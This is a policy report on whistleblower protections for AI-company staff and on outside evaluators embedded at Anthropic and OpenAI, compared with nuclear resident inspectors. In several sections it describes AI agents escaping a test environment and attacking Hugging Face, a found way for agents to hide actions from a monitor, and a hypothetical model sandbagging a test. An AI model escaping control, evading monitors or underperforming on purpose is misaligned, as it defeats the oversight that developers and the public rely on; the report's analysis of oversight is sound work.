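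A covered employee can report a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety, but only if it results from a *catastrophic risk*. This means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must do one of three things:

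- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- escape the control of its developer or user.

A concern that a model could help a poisoner kill 30 people falls short of the threshold. The law requires only reasonable cause to believe in the danger, so the employee does not have to prove the death toll. But the employee still has to estimate how many people might die, which a nuclear worker reporting a vibrating pump never has to do. It is also unclear whether the law covers reports about a cyberattack that destroys only property, because such an attack could count as a catastrophic risk without endangering anyone's health or safety.

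Reporting a violation is often easier. SB 53 requires a large developer to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and forbids materially false or misleading statements about those risks. If the company promised the biological weapons test in its framework, cutting the test short and describing it as complete probably broke both rules. The colleague who maintains the computers could report this too, because section 1102.5, California's general whistleblower law, protects any employee who reports a violation. The colleague has a problem only when the company has broken no rule or promise, for example because it never planned to run the test.

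A covered employee who sues over retaliation has much the same favourable burden of proof as a nuclear worker under section 211. The employee can also ask for a temporary order before the case ends, such as one to stop a dismissal. When deciding whether to grant it, the court must consider the chilling effect on other covered employees.

### Telling the Attorney General or the company

SB 53 protects covered employees who report to the state Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager with authority over them, or another covered employee with the power to investigate or correct the problem. They can call the Attorney General's whistleblower hotline, which is about two decades older than SB 53 and takes reports about all kinds of employers.

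The list leaves out the Office of Emergency Services, although developers have to report critical safety incidents to it within 15 days. Members of the public can also report incidents there, but the office has to review only the developers' reports. If an employee uses this route to warn of a danger that breaks no law, the office might therefore not read the report, and the employee might not be protected for making it.

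Employees can report some dangers that the Attorney General cannot penalize under SB 53. The law's penalties apply when a large developer fails to publish or send a required document, makes a forbidden statement, fails to report an incident or departs from its own framework. If a company has done none of these, an employee can still lawfully warn that its model is dangerous, but the Attorney General would have to use another law against the company or pass the warning to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or another state agency. SB 53 gives no official the power to suspend training or station an inspector at a company.

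A large developer must also run an internal process through which covered employees can report anonymously. Every month, it must update the person who made the report on its investigation and any action taken. In practice, this requires a way to reply to someone the company cannot identify, such as an anonymous inbox. At least once a quarter, the company must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except those accused in the report concerned.

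These rules would get the engineer's concern to the board even if the head of testing wanted to suppress it. But a quarterly deadline is too slow for a model that the company plans to release next week, and SB 53 doesn't require the company to delay the release. The law also sets no deadline for the Attorney General to answer an employee, although it requires the company to give monthly updates.

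Developers must tell covered employees about these rights, either by posting a notice at the workplace or by sending one each year and having employees acknowledge it. Remote staff must receive a notice too. In *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, Luskin (2025) praised this requirement and the law's secure channel for reports. But each company writes its own notice, whereas the NRC writes Form 3 for the whole nuclear industry. Developers also don't have to notify staff outside the covered group, who most need to learn that they have only the general law and may never hear about either law.

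From 1 January 2027, the Attorney General must publish a yearly report with anonymised, aggregated information about covered employees' reports. It will leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, a developer's cybersecurity, an employee's confidentiality, public safety or national security. There are so few large developers that even the number of reports could identify one of them, so the first editions may reveal little.

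### New York, Illinois and Britain

An engineer in New York can more easily report dangerous activity that is legal. Section 740 of the state's labour law protects employees who report an employer's activity that they reasonably believe poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, whether or not the activity breaks the law. The employee doesn't need a particular job title, and the danger doesn't have to threaten 50 people. The law also covers former employees and many independent contractors.

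In New York, however, employees are expected to try to tell a supervisor before they go to a public body. They can skip this step in several situations, including when they reasonably fear that the supervisor would destroy evidence and when the danger is imminent and serious. An engineer who suspects managers of approving the false test report might rely on the first exception, but would be wise to ask a lawyer first.

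Sayidali and colleagues single out New York as the state that protects reports of more than legal violations. Illinois has also done so since January 2025, when its general Whistleblower Act began to cover reports of substantial and specific dangers to employees, public health or safety. These general laws already apply to AI companies, but New York's frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, doesn't take effect until 1 January 2027. It creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which should give employees a more obvious place to report.

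In Britain, a worker can also make a protected disclosure about lawful conduct that is likely to endanger anyone's health or safety, and a contract term that tries to prevent this has no effect. Choosing the recipient is difficult, because the Information Commissioner handles personal data and the Health and Safety Executive handles workplace safety, but neither is an obvious authority on a model that might help someone make a biological weapon. The AI Security Institute, a government body, tests frontier models and has the relevant expertise, but it is not a regulator.

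Workers who go to someone other than their employer or the right prescribed person usually have to meet stricter conditions to be protected. For example, they may have to show that they had already told their employer, or that they reasonably feared retaliation or the destruction of evidence. British law relaxes these conditions for an exceptionally serious failure, and can then protect even a disclosure to a journalist if it was reasonable. But a tribunal decides whether it was reasonable only after the worker has spoken, so the worker takes a considerable risk.

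### The European AI Office's whistleblower tool

The only one of these routes that a regulator built for AI is in the European Union. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees the most capable general-purpose models, launched its whistleblower tool on 24 November 2025, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Office Launches Whistleblower Tool To Report AI Act Breaches*. People with a professional connection to a developer can use it to report suspected breaches of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026) explains that these people include employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies.

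According to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, people can report anonymously in any official EU language and attach documents. They can then use a secure inbox to follow the report's progress and answer the office's questions, still without giving a name. This solves much of the problem with the anonymous report about Quad Cities, which was too vague for the NRC to evaluate. If the engineer writes only that "testing was inadequate", an official can ask which test and when it stopped.

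The office takes other complaints about AI Act infringements through a separate form. The Commission's page does not give the number of reports received through either route.

For its first eight months, the European Commission's whistleblower tool for the AI Act offered confidentiality but no legal protection from retaliation. Digital Watch's *EU unveils AI whistleblower tool* reported that the Commission acknowledged this gap and stressed the tool's encryption. Protection under the EU Whistleblower Directive began on 2 August 2026, according to Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act* (2025).

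The Directive protects people who had reasonable grounds to believe their information was true, even if they turn out to be wrong. They can report to an authority without telling the employer first. If the employer then dismisses them, it has to prove it had another reason. EU countries apply the Directive through their own laws, so an engineer in Dublin and one in Paris would bring their claims under different statutes.

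A report has to concern a breach of EU law, but in practice this covers more than California's general law does, because the AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, and report serious incidents. A company that knows its model could help make a biological weapon and does nothing about it may well be breaching the duty to reduce risk. That duty therefore lets engineers report some of the dangers they could report under New York's "danger" test. The engineer still has to connect the danger to a duty in the Act, and people can disagree about how much a developer has to do to reduce a risk.

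The AI Office can also act on what it learns. Since August 2026 it has been able to demand information from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models, require changes and fine companies that break the rules. It is the recipient in the table most like the NRC, although it has no resident inspectors at the developers.

An engineer in San Francisco could probably use the tool as well, if the company offers its model in Europe. But Irish or French employment law probably would not cover a dismissal in California, and SB 53 does not list foreign regulators as recipients of reports, so the engineer's main protection would be anonymity.

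### The federal "substantial and specific danger" test

The United States has no federal law written for AI whistleblowers. Staff at listed companies may have protection under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act if their report concerns securities fraud or a breach of Securities and Exchange Commission rules, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows*. An engineer who wants to warn about a biological weapon could argue that a false safety report misled investors, but this is an indirect way to raise the concern.

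U.S. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, and five co-sponsors from both parties introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* on 15 May 2025. It would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report AI-related violations of federal law, weak security that could let someone steal the technology, or a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. This last protection covers warnings about lawful conduct, and LawAI, a legal research organisation, considers it the bill's most important feature.

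The phrase comes from the law that protects federal employees, so courts have already interpreted it. Teresa Chambers, the head of the US Park Police, lost her job after she told a newspaper that staff shortages endangered the public. In 2010 a federal appeals court said judges in such cases should consider how likely the harm is, how soon it might happen and how bad it would be.

Under that approach, an employee of an AI company who says that future models might one day escape human control would probably fail, because the danger is remote and vague. An employee who says a particular model has twice broken out of its test environment and will get internet access tonight has a much stronger case. The number of possible victims would matter, but the employee wouldn't have to show that it exceeded 50.

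Sayidali and colleagues apply the test to a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models escaped a test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It is unclear whether any current federal law would have protected an employee who foresaw this and warned the government. The bill would probably help, though the employee would still have to argue that an attack on one company endangered public safety or national security. California's threshold would have been harder to meet, because the employee would have needed to foresee more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.

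The bill's supporters tend to overlook that the text on Senator Grassley's website defines a violation as a failure to respond to a danger, rather than as the danger itself. An employee who reports a new danger before the company has had time to respond might therefore fall outside the definition. A company could also argue that it was already studying the problem. The bill softens this by protecting anyone who reasonably believes that a violation has occurred, but protecting reports of the danger itself would be simpler.

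Legisletter's *S. 1792* says that the bill would let a worker who suffered retaliation win reinstatement and double back pay. Workers would have six years to file a claim, compared with 180 days for nuclear workers, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). The bill would stop companies from using agreements signed in advance to force disputes into private arbitration. It offers no reward for reporting. AIWI, which supports the bill, notes that it protects only employees and independent contractors. The European tool also accepts reports from shareholders and members of management bodies.

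### The bill's prospects

The bill went to the Senate's health, education and labour committee. Twenty-two groups wrote to the committee's chairman in support, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. In June 2026 Grassley and Chris Coons, a Democrat, proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. In late September Grassley also tried to pass the whistleblower bill itself by unanimous consent. This procedure is quick, but any single senator can block it, as CBS News' *Senate Democrats block House-passed data center bill aimed at addressing energy costs* explains about another AI measure. On 5 November Legal 500 still described the whistleblower bill as pending.

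Congress was still negotiating the defence bill at the end of November. If neither it nor the separate bill passes before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce the protections.

The November 2026 elections gave Democrats majorities in both houses of Congress, including 56 of the 100 Senate seats (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, is a new member of the House. His plans for federal AI law include whistleblower protections, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The protections already have Republican sponsors, which should help under a Republican president. But 56 votes are too few to end a filibuster, and whistleblower protections will compete for Congress's time with data centres, chip exports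 and safety rules.

A federal law could also weaken what some states already offer. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill, would require safety plans, incident reports and outside reviews. Its original version would also have replaced the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Lori Trahan, the bill's Democratic co-author, has been reworking it to override only weaker state laws. If Congress returns to the broader version, the effect on employees will depend on whether it replaces only the states' rules for developers or also the separate chapter on retaliation in California's SB 53. General whistleblower laws like New York's would probably be safer, because they do not single out AI.

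### Confidentiality agreements and trade secrets

A legal right to report is of limited use to an employee who has signed a contract forbidding it and cannot tell whether the law or the contract prevails. SB 53 settles this for covered employees by banning contracts that prevent the reports it protects. Workers also cannot sign away their rights under the EU Directive. Elsewhere in the United States, whether the contract holds may depend on the state and the agreement's exact wording. An employee with equity at stake may stay silent even if the company would lose in court.

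Trade secrets present a separate difficulty, because the best evidence that a model is dangerous is often confidential technical data. A 2016 federal law gives people immunity for disclosing a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The immunity would cover the engineer who shows an official the record of the unfinished test, if the engineer suspects that the false report broke the law, but it would not clearly cover someone who discloses similar records to show that a lawful model is dangerous.

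Employees can reduce the risk by describing a document and where to find it, without copying it. An official with the power to demand records can then ask the company for it. This works less well with a recipient such as a member of Congress, who may have to persuade a committee to issue a subpoena. This approach also gives the company a chance to work out who knew about the document.

### Recipients without technical staff

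Suppose the engineer reports that the model hid its abilities by deliberately doing badly on the part of the test that colleagues completed. An official has to judge from logs and test results whether this happened or the test was faulty. The AI Office employs technical staff and can evaluate the model. In California, the report goes to a law office through a hotline that also takes calls about unpaid wages and accounting fraud.

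A lawyer who receives model logs is in a weaker position than the resident inspectors at Davis-Besse, who could have called corrosion specialists. The California Attorney General can pass a report to a federal or state agency with more expertise, but must first strongly consider the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security. SB 53 also lets employees report directly to "a federal authority" but doesn't specify which one, so they have to work out which office would understand the problem.

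An official could understand the logs most quickly by asking the developer to explain them, as the NRC asks a licensee about a pump. That is reasonable for an honest mistake in a test, but here the official would be relying on the company whose published report the engineer says is false.

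## Outside evaluators inside AI companies

An outside specialist working inside the company could read those logs without relying on the developer to explain them. Anthropic and OpenAI began admitting such specialists in 2026. These embedded evaluators are the AI industry's closest equivalent to resident inspectors, but they come from private organisations and enter only if the company they examine agrees.

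### From remote tests to a desk on site

For several years, outside evaluators mostly tested AI models remotely. The developer gave them access to an early version of a model, and they sent it questions and tasks. OpenAI has supported such tests since the launch of GPT-4, and those for GPT-5 covered subjects including deception and hacking.

Remote tests can show what a model can do, but they reveal much less about whether a company's staff would notice if the model misbehaved on the company's own computers. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) argues that this gap matters more now that developers use their most capable models in their own research and for safety-critical tasks.

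METR is a Californian non-profit that evaluates AI models. In March 2026, one of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on their own. The attacks exposed several previously unknown weaknesses.

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit, did two separate pieces of work inside OpenAI. The first was an investigation of the break-in. Three researchers had two days on site, and OpenAI later invited them back twice, for a total of six days, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). METR reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack.

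Six days was very little time to investigate an incident of that size. Charnock and colleagues note that the investigators could not question the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. The investigators had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents. One of the researchers, Ryan Greenblatt, said afterwards that the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

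The second piece of work was a review of the system that monitors OpenAI's agents. METR and Redwood each sent one researcher between 21 July and 11 August, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. They could see internal code and documents and speak to some technical staff. Their findings included a way agents could have hidden hundreds of their actions from the monitor. OpenAI told the researchers it had fixed every weakness that affected its working safeguards, but the researchers had not checked the fixes.

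OpenAI staff accompanied both researchers on site, and the researchers used OpenAI devices that never left the building. These are sensible precautions against theft, but they mean the researchers can't talk privately with staff as easily as an NRC resident inspector can.

Remote testing has security problems too. In two incidents separate from the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI models reached the public internet during cybersecurity tests run by outside partners. Charnock and colleagues count tighter physical security as one of the main benefits of bringing evaluators on site.

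### Two pledges and a voluntary accord

In an essay published on 12 September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly. He committed Anthropic to hosting embedded evaluators whether or not other companies did. He wanted outsiders to be able to verify that developers follow the safety practices they claim to. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same day that OpenAI would give independent evaluators "employee-like access".

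Taken literally, that is a large promise, because an ordinary employee can read internal messages, sit in on meetings and ask a colleague why a test ended early. METR gave a more technical version in October, when it said evaluators should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions.

OpenAI began to set conditions within days. By 22 September it had published four areas it wanted outside assessors to examine and seven principles for their work (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). One principle gives the company time to fix problems before the assessors publish them. A delay is reasonable for a security hole that others could exploit, but less reasonable for a finding that the company skipped a test.

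On 29 September President Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court.

OpenAI later presented its embedded assessments as support for its commitments under the accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. OpenAI says the accord commits it to independent assessments of its safety controls, which is less than Altman had promised. A company could satisfy the accord by hiring an auditor who reads selected documents for a month and never speaks to an engineer.

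Charnock and colleagues cite an Illinois act, SB 315, that requires large frontier developers to hire a third party each year to audit their compliance with it. This legal requirement is harder to abandon than a pledge, but it doesn't place anyone on site for the rest of the year.

### Accenture at Anthropic

Anthropic named its first embedded evaluator on 18 September. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, will lead the work. Faculty sells software that helps companies make decisions and has also worked with AI labs, according to eWeek's *Accenture Expands AI Capabilities With Faculty Acquisition*.

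Faculty will test Anthropic's models and safeguards. Anthropic says embedded evaluators will have access "comparable to an employee's", which lets them observe models during training, follow decisions about how the company builds and releases them, and speak directly to employees. They can also check whether Anthropic is keeping its safety commitments, and report incidents.

This is close to what a worker with a concern would need. An engineer could tell an evaluator that colleagues had cut a test short, and the evaluator could compare that with what the company had promised. But Anthropic also said that many details were still undecided, and that no standards existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. Before saying anything, the engineer would want to know whether the evaluator might tell a manager who had raised the concern.

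Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of evaluation over five years. Anthropic will pay Accenture directly, although it said that in the long term the money should come from "pooled or government sources", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. In *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, Stanciuc (2026) noted that it is odd for a company to choose one funding arrangement while saying another would be better.

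Accenture's other business with Anthropic is a more serious objection than the fee. Anthropic (2025) announced in December that the two companies were forming a joint business group to help large firms adopt its Claude models, and that about 30,000 Accenture staff would be trained on them. A damaging report on Claude could therefore reduce Accenture's sales. Accenture had announced a similar partnership with OpenAI a few days earlier, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025). That makes Accenture less dependent on Anthropic, but also gives the firm a reason to want the whole industry to look safe.

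On the day of Anthropic's announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter about what would make embedded evaluators independent. They said AI companies should not own or govern an evaluator, the evaluator should have no other significant business with them, and its payment should not depend on its findings. Accenture appears to fail the second condition.

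Evaluators without ties to AI companies are hard to find. METR says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives. It was in talks with Anthropic about joining some of the work at its own expense. But critics, including the former White House AI adviser David Sacks, question METR's independence because of its links to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR is also so small that it sent only one or two people to each of its early assessments, while a consulting firm could send many more.

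Using several evaluators would help, since one could catch problems that another had an interest in overlooking. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports that Anthropic's deal with Accenture is not exclusive, and that Anthropic said in September it would name other evaluators within weeks.

### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI announced its own arrangements on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It calls its embedded evaluators "assessors" and has signed agreements with four research organisations that study the safety of AI models: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The table gives the terms that OpenAI and the assessors published, many of which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes on his blog, thezvi.

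| Assessor | What it examines | Length | What it can use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Four months, with a team of six | Selected models, training data, test results, monitoring records and some researchers |
| METR | Bad behaviour during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards | A first phase that covers this one run | Saved versions of the model, records of what it did and records from the monitors |
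| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its developers intend | Six weeks, with about eight more intended in early 2027 | Selected models, the tests and their results, safety documents and some researchers |
| Goodfire | What happens inside a model while it trains | Continuing work alongside training runs | OpenAI's internal models and systems, which it studies with its own software |

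Apollo has the most clearly defined task. It will assess four claims: that training did not reward models for undermining their developers, that demanding tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it when used inside the company, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. Each claim could turn out to be false, so the assessment is more informative than a general review of whether OpenAI takes safety seriously.

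METR sets its own priorities and designs its own experiments, but only for one training run. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR had proposed something broader. METR had also asked to analyse incidents inside the company, giving the Hugging Face break-in as an example. The two have agreed in principle to a second, wider assessment of OpenAI's monitoring but have not settled its scope.

Goodfire's work looks least like inspection, because its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, who will use the results to improve their models. Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement resembles contract work.

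OpenAI also has considerable influence over the assessors. In many cases it approves each member of the team, according to Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright. OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo because of security risks, intellectual property or technical difficulty. Each reason can be legitimate, but a company that wanted to hide a bad result could probably use one of them as a pretext.

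None of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, which was the main purpose Amodei gave for embedded evaluators. If the engineer who knows about the unfinished biological weapons test worked at OpenAI, the engineer's report would probably fall outside every assessor's remit. The four projects concern whether models pursue the wrong goals, not whether a model could help a person make a weapon. An NRC inspector who received such a report would have had to pass it on.

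### Who may talk to an assessor

Suppose an OpenAI engineer has seen a model hide its actions from a monitor, which is what Apollo is there to study, and meets an Apollo researcher at the coffee machine. The engineer is not among the employees OpenAI has approved in advance to speak to the assessors. Apollo then has to involve OpenAI before the two can discuss anything of substance, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, an NPR report.

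At that point the engineer has lost the main benefit of a direct channel. The company knows that someone wants to talk, probably knows who, and can decide whether the conversation takes place. This is almost the opposite of the NRC's practice, and a cautious engineer would probably say nothing.

OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not yet on the list. This helps only when the assessor already knows whom to ask for, and the only person to have noticed a problem may be an employee nobody outside the company has heard of.

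Sydney Von Arx, the founder of Nightingale, an AI safety research group, said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to speak to employees. That fits the terms thezvi quotes, which mention researchers who can provide context for Apollo and Transluce but not for the other two. She pointed out that outside researchers can learn from interviews what they are missing. An assessor can study a monitor's records for weeks without learning that staff switch it off during maintenance, because nobody thought to write that down.

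No assessor has access to OpenAI's internal Slack, the messaging system where staff discuss their work. Its messages record what people said before they knew an outsider would ask. If a manager had written "skip the last two runs, we ship on Friday", an assessor with access could find the message without exposing any employee as a source, instead of needing someone to come forward.

OpenAI has reasons for caution, since company messages contain trade secrets, personal matters and legal advice, and AI companies fear that evaluators could carry information to rivals. Charnock and colleagues accept this risk and list ways to reduce it, such as vetting evaluators, limiting what they can take off site, and making them wait before they work for a competitor. They also list supervising evaluators' activity, but evaluators can't have private conversations if the supervisor follows them into the room.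 Giving evaluators a private office, like the one NRC resident inspectors have, would help.

### What the assessors can publish

In the summer review of OpenAI's monitoring, METR and Redwood gave the company a 61-page report and agreed to publish only a broad summary. According to CNA, OpenAI could remove sensitive information, and the reviewers could not say what it had removed. Readers therefore could not judge how much the cuts mattered. METR and Redwood said they expected more openness in later evaluations.

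Apollo has obtained better terms. It will publish two reports that set out its methods, its conclusions and any questions it could not assess. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but cannot ask for removals merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how any cuts affect its conclusions.

An extra rule applies to information from employees. Apollo can publish material based on its discussions with OpenAI staff only if it establishes the point independently or OpenAI formally *attests* to it by confirming it in a statement. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

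Suppose an approved employee tells Apollo that a monitor was off for three days in October. If Apollo can see the monitoring records and they show the gap, it can publish the gap without mentioning the employee. Without access to those records, Apollo has to ask OpenAI to confirm the outage, and the request may reveal who talked, particularly if only four people ran the monitor.

The rule keeps rumours out of a public report, and the NRC would not publish an unchecked remark as a finding either. But when the NRC doubts a company, it can send its own inspector to check. Apollo may only be able to report that OpenAI declined to confirm something. That could still be valuable, because a company that often refuses to confirm things will have to explain why.

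Transluce is under a tighter restriction and will not be able to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although the models that broke into Hugging Face were internal. Its findings on internal models may help OpenAI's staff, but the public will have to rely on the company's own account of them.

Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators publish a detailed report at least every three months and keep control of the text, with developers having a narrow right to remove sensitive details. They also recommend that the developer then publish a plan for responding to the evaluators' recommendations, and that the most serious unresolved problems go to the company's board, then to a government body if that fails. Without the option of going to government, an evaluator who finds an urgent danger and cannot persuade the company may be able to do little except wait for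 the next report.

### The October dismissals

In October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and a colleague named Wang. All three had worked closely on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, according to thezvi, and Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for the outside investigators.

The three say OpenAI punished them for pressing for safety and for their contact with outside evaluators. OpenAI says they mishandled sensitive information and denies retaliating.

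Describing the week he left, Balesni said he had seen outside auditors negotiating with OpenAI over small improvements in their access. He asked colleagues why this was necessary when Altman had already publicly promised employee-like access, and he said nobody had a good answer. After the November announcement, Korbak called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to withdraw quietly.

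It is not publicly known exactly what information the three shared, who received it, whether OpenAI had authorised similar sharing before, or whether the company treats other employees the same way when they break the same rules. If Korbak sent an investigator a log that the investigator had permission to see, a dismissal would look like punishment for doing his job. If one of the three had passed on unrelated trade secrets, the company would have a much stronger case. Both sides could be partly right, since an employer can enforce a genuine rule more harshly against people it finds troublesome.

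Two parts of the NRC's four-part test for retaliation are in dispute here: OpenAI's motive and whether the law protected what the three did. OpenAI plainly took action against them, and it knew about their work with the evaluators because it had assigned at least some of it. It is doubtful that the law protected their contact with the evaluators, who are not among the recipients listed in California's frontier AI law. Complaints to managers might be better protected.

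If the OpenAI dismissals had happened at a nuclear plant, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could have investigated the motive. Outsiders have two conflicting accounts, and that will probably not change unless a court or an agency examines the evidence.

An OpenAI employee on the approved list now has to decide how frankly to answer an assessor's questions, knowing that three people who dealt with assessors lost their jobs in a dispute over shared information. Even if OpenAI was entirely justified, employees who don't know what they may share will tend to say less than they're allowed to. The company could reduce this effect by publishing a list of what employees may tell assessors and promising not to discipline anyone for answering an assessor's question honestly.

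### How evaluators compare with resident inspectors

The table sets the two AI arrangements beside the NRC's resident inspectors.

| | NRC resident inspector | Accenture's Faculty at Anthropic | OpenAI's assessors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer | A public regulator | A consulting firm that Anthropic pays and does other business with | Four outside research organisations, with OpenAI approving many team members |
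| Legal power | A right of entry, backed by an agency that can fine or close a plant | None beyond the agreement | None beyond the agreements |
| Private talks with staff | With any worker | Direct talks promised, with details undecided in September | Apollo can speak to approved staff, and to others only after involving OpenAI |
| Freedom to publish | The NRC decides, not the company | No agreed standard in September | Apollo can publish two reports after redactions; Transluce cannot publish on internal-only models |
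| Tenure | Up to seven years at one site | Investment planned over five years | Four months for Apollo, six weeks for Transluce |
| Who can end the arrangement | The NRC | Anthropic, since no law requires it to host evaluators | OpenAI, for the same reason |

The evaluators have an advantage in technical expertise, which the table leaves out. At Davis-Besse, the resident inspectors saw the rust but did not know what it meant. Apollo and METR employ specialists in misbehaving models, who can run their own experiments on what they find. Few government offices could match that today.

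Outside evaluators are weakest at hearing from people they did not plan to meet. Resident inspectors pick up concerns because staff see them regularly for years and can talk to them without asking permission. An assessor on a six-week project will leave before most staff know the project exists. Short stays reduce the risk that evaluators become too friendly with the company, but the company's power to choose evaluators and end their access probably matters more, because an organisation that hopes to return next year has a reason to word its report gently.

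Public authorities have stronger tools than outside evaluators. California sued OpenAI in the week of the company's November announcement, and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro. In a lawsuit, a court can order a company to hand over internal messages, including the Slack conversations that no evaluator can read. But a lawsuit comes after the harm, while evaluators might notice a fault in time to prevent it.

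### Whether a limited start is worth having

The best argument for these pilots is that the early ones found faults. One person found previously unknown weaknesses at Anthropic in three weeks, and two people found a way that OpenAI's agents could evade their monitor. A stronger arrangement that begins in 2028 would have come too late to catch these faults.

OpenAI accepted assessors voluntarily and chose credible ones. It is also right to say that the industry has no standards for this work yet. Companies and evaluators have to learn from experience how to share a building without leaking secrets and how long it takes to agree on a redaction. Nathan Calvin, who works on AI policy, criticised METR's scope as extremely narrow but considered the projects reasonable if OpenAI treats them as a first step. The NRC's resident programme also grew out of a small trial.

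That precedent is only partly reassuring. The agency that ran the nuclear trial extended it to every plant without asking the plants' owners, but each AI company decides whether to expand its own trial. Limited pilots could also make matters worse if the public comes to believe that an independent group is watching the whole company when it is studying only one training run.

Charnock and colleagues want companies to start now, but regard short, periodic reviews as a stopgap until evaluators can work continuously. Apollo Research is now taking part in embedded evaluations, and its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) similarly calls them a good first step. It warns that they "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if companies ignore the findings when they make decisions.

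OpenAI says it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. At the end of November, the clearest sign of this was the second Transluce project, planned for early 2027. It would include information on how test results affect the decision to release a model, which none of the first four projects covers. METR's wider review of the monitoring system still depended on the two sides agreeing on its scope.

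## Designing a channel for staff at a frontier AI training site

Embedded evaluators can enter an AI company only with its permission. A government that wanted something closer to the NRC's arrangement would need to appoint officials with a legal right to be there and give staff a way to reach them. It would also have to decide where to station those officials, which is harder for AI than for a reactor.

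### Where the site is

An inspector based at a nuclear plant can walk to almost anything that matters. A training run is more spread out. In a run, a developer produces a model by making vast numbers of calculations on thousands of chips. Suppose those chips are in a Texas data centre that belongs to another company, the researchers who direct the run work in San Francisco, a few engineers watch it overnight from London, and the logs are on a cloud provider's servers in Virginia. A resident inspector at the data centre would learn little about the model.

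It can even be hard to say what belongs to a training run, because runs often fail and restart from an earlier saved version, and developers use some models to produce training data for others. Partly for this reason, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that the law should cover large developers, identified for example by their annual spending on AI research, rather than particular models. Their paper is about regulation in general, but the argument also suits workers' reports, because an engineer who sees something alarming shouldn't have to calculate whether the run is large enough to be covered before reporting it.

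Treating the whole company as the site has a drawback, since a large technology firm employs many people who never work on a frontier model. The channel could still take reports from all of them but only about dangers from the company's most capable models. Officials would then have a right of access to the offices, logs and data centre used for those models, whoever owns the building. They should probably work near the researchers and engineers and visit the data centre regularly.

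### What each group of staff could notice

The people who might see a danger do very different jobs, and some work for other companies. The examples in the table are invented.

| Staff | What they might notice | What might keep them quiet |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers | A safety test that colleagues cut short, or a model that behaves better when it can tell it is being tested | Company shares, and doubt about what a strange result means |
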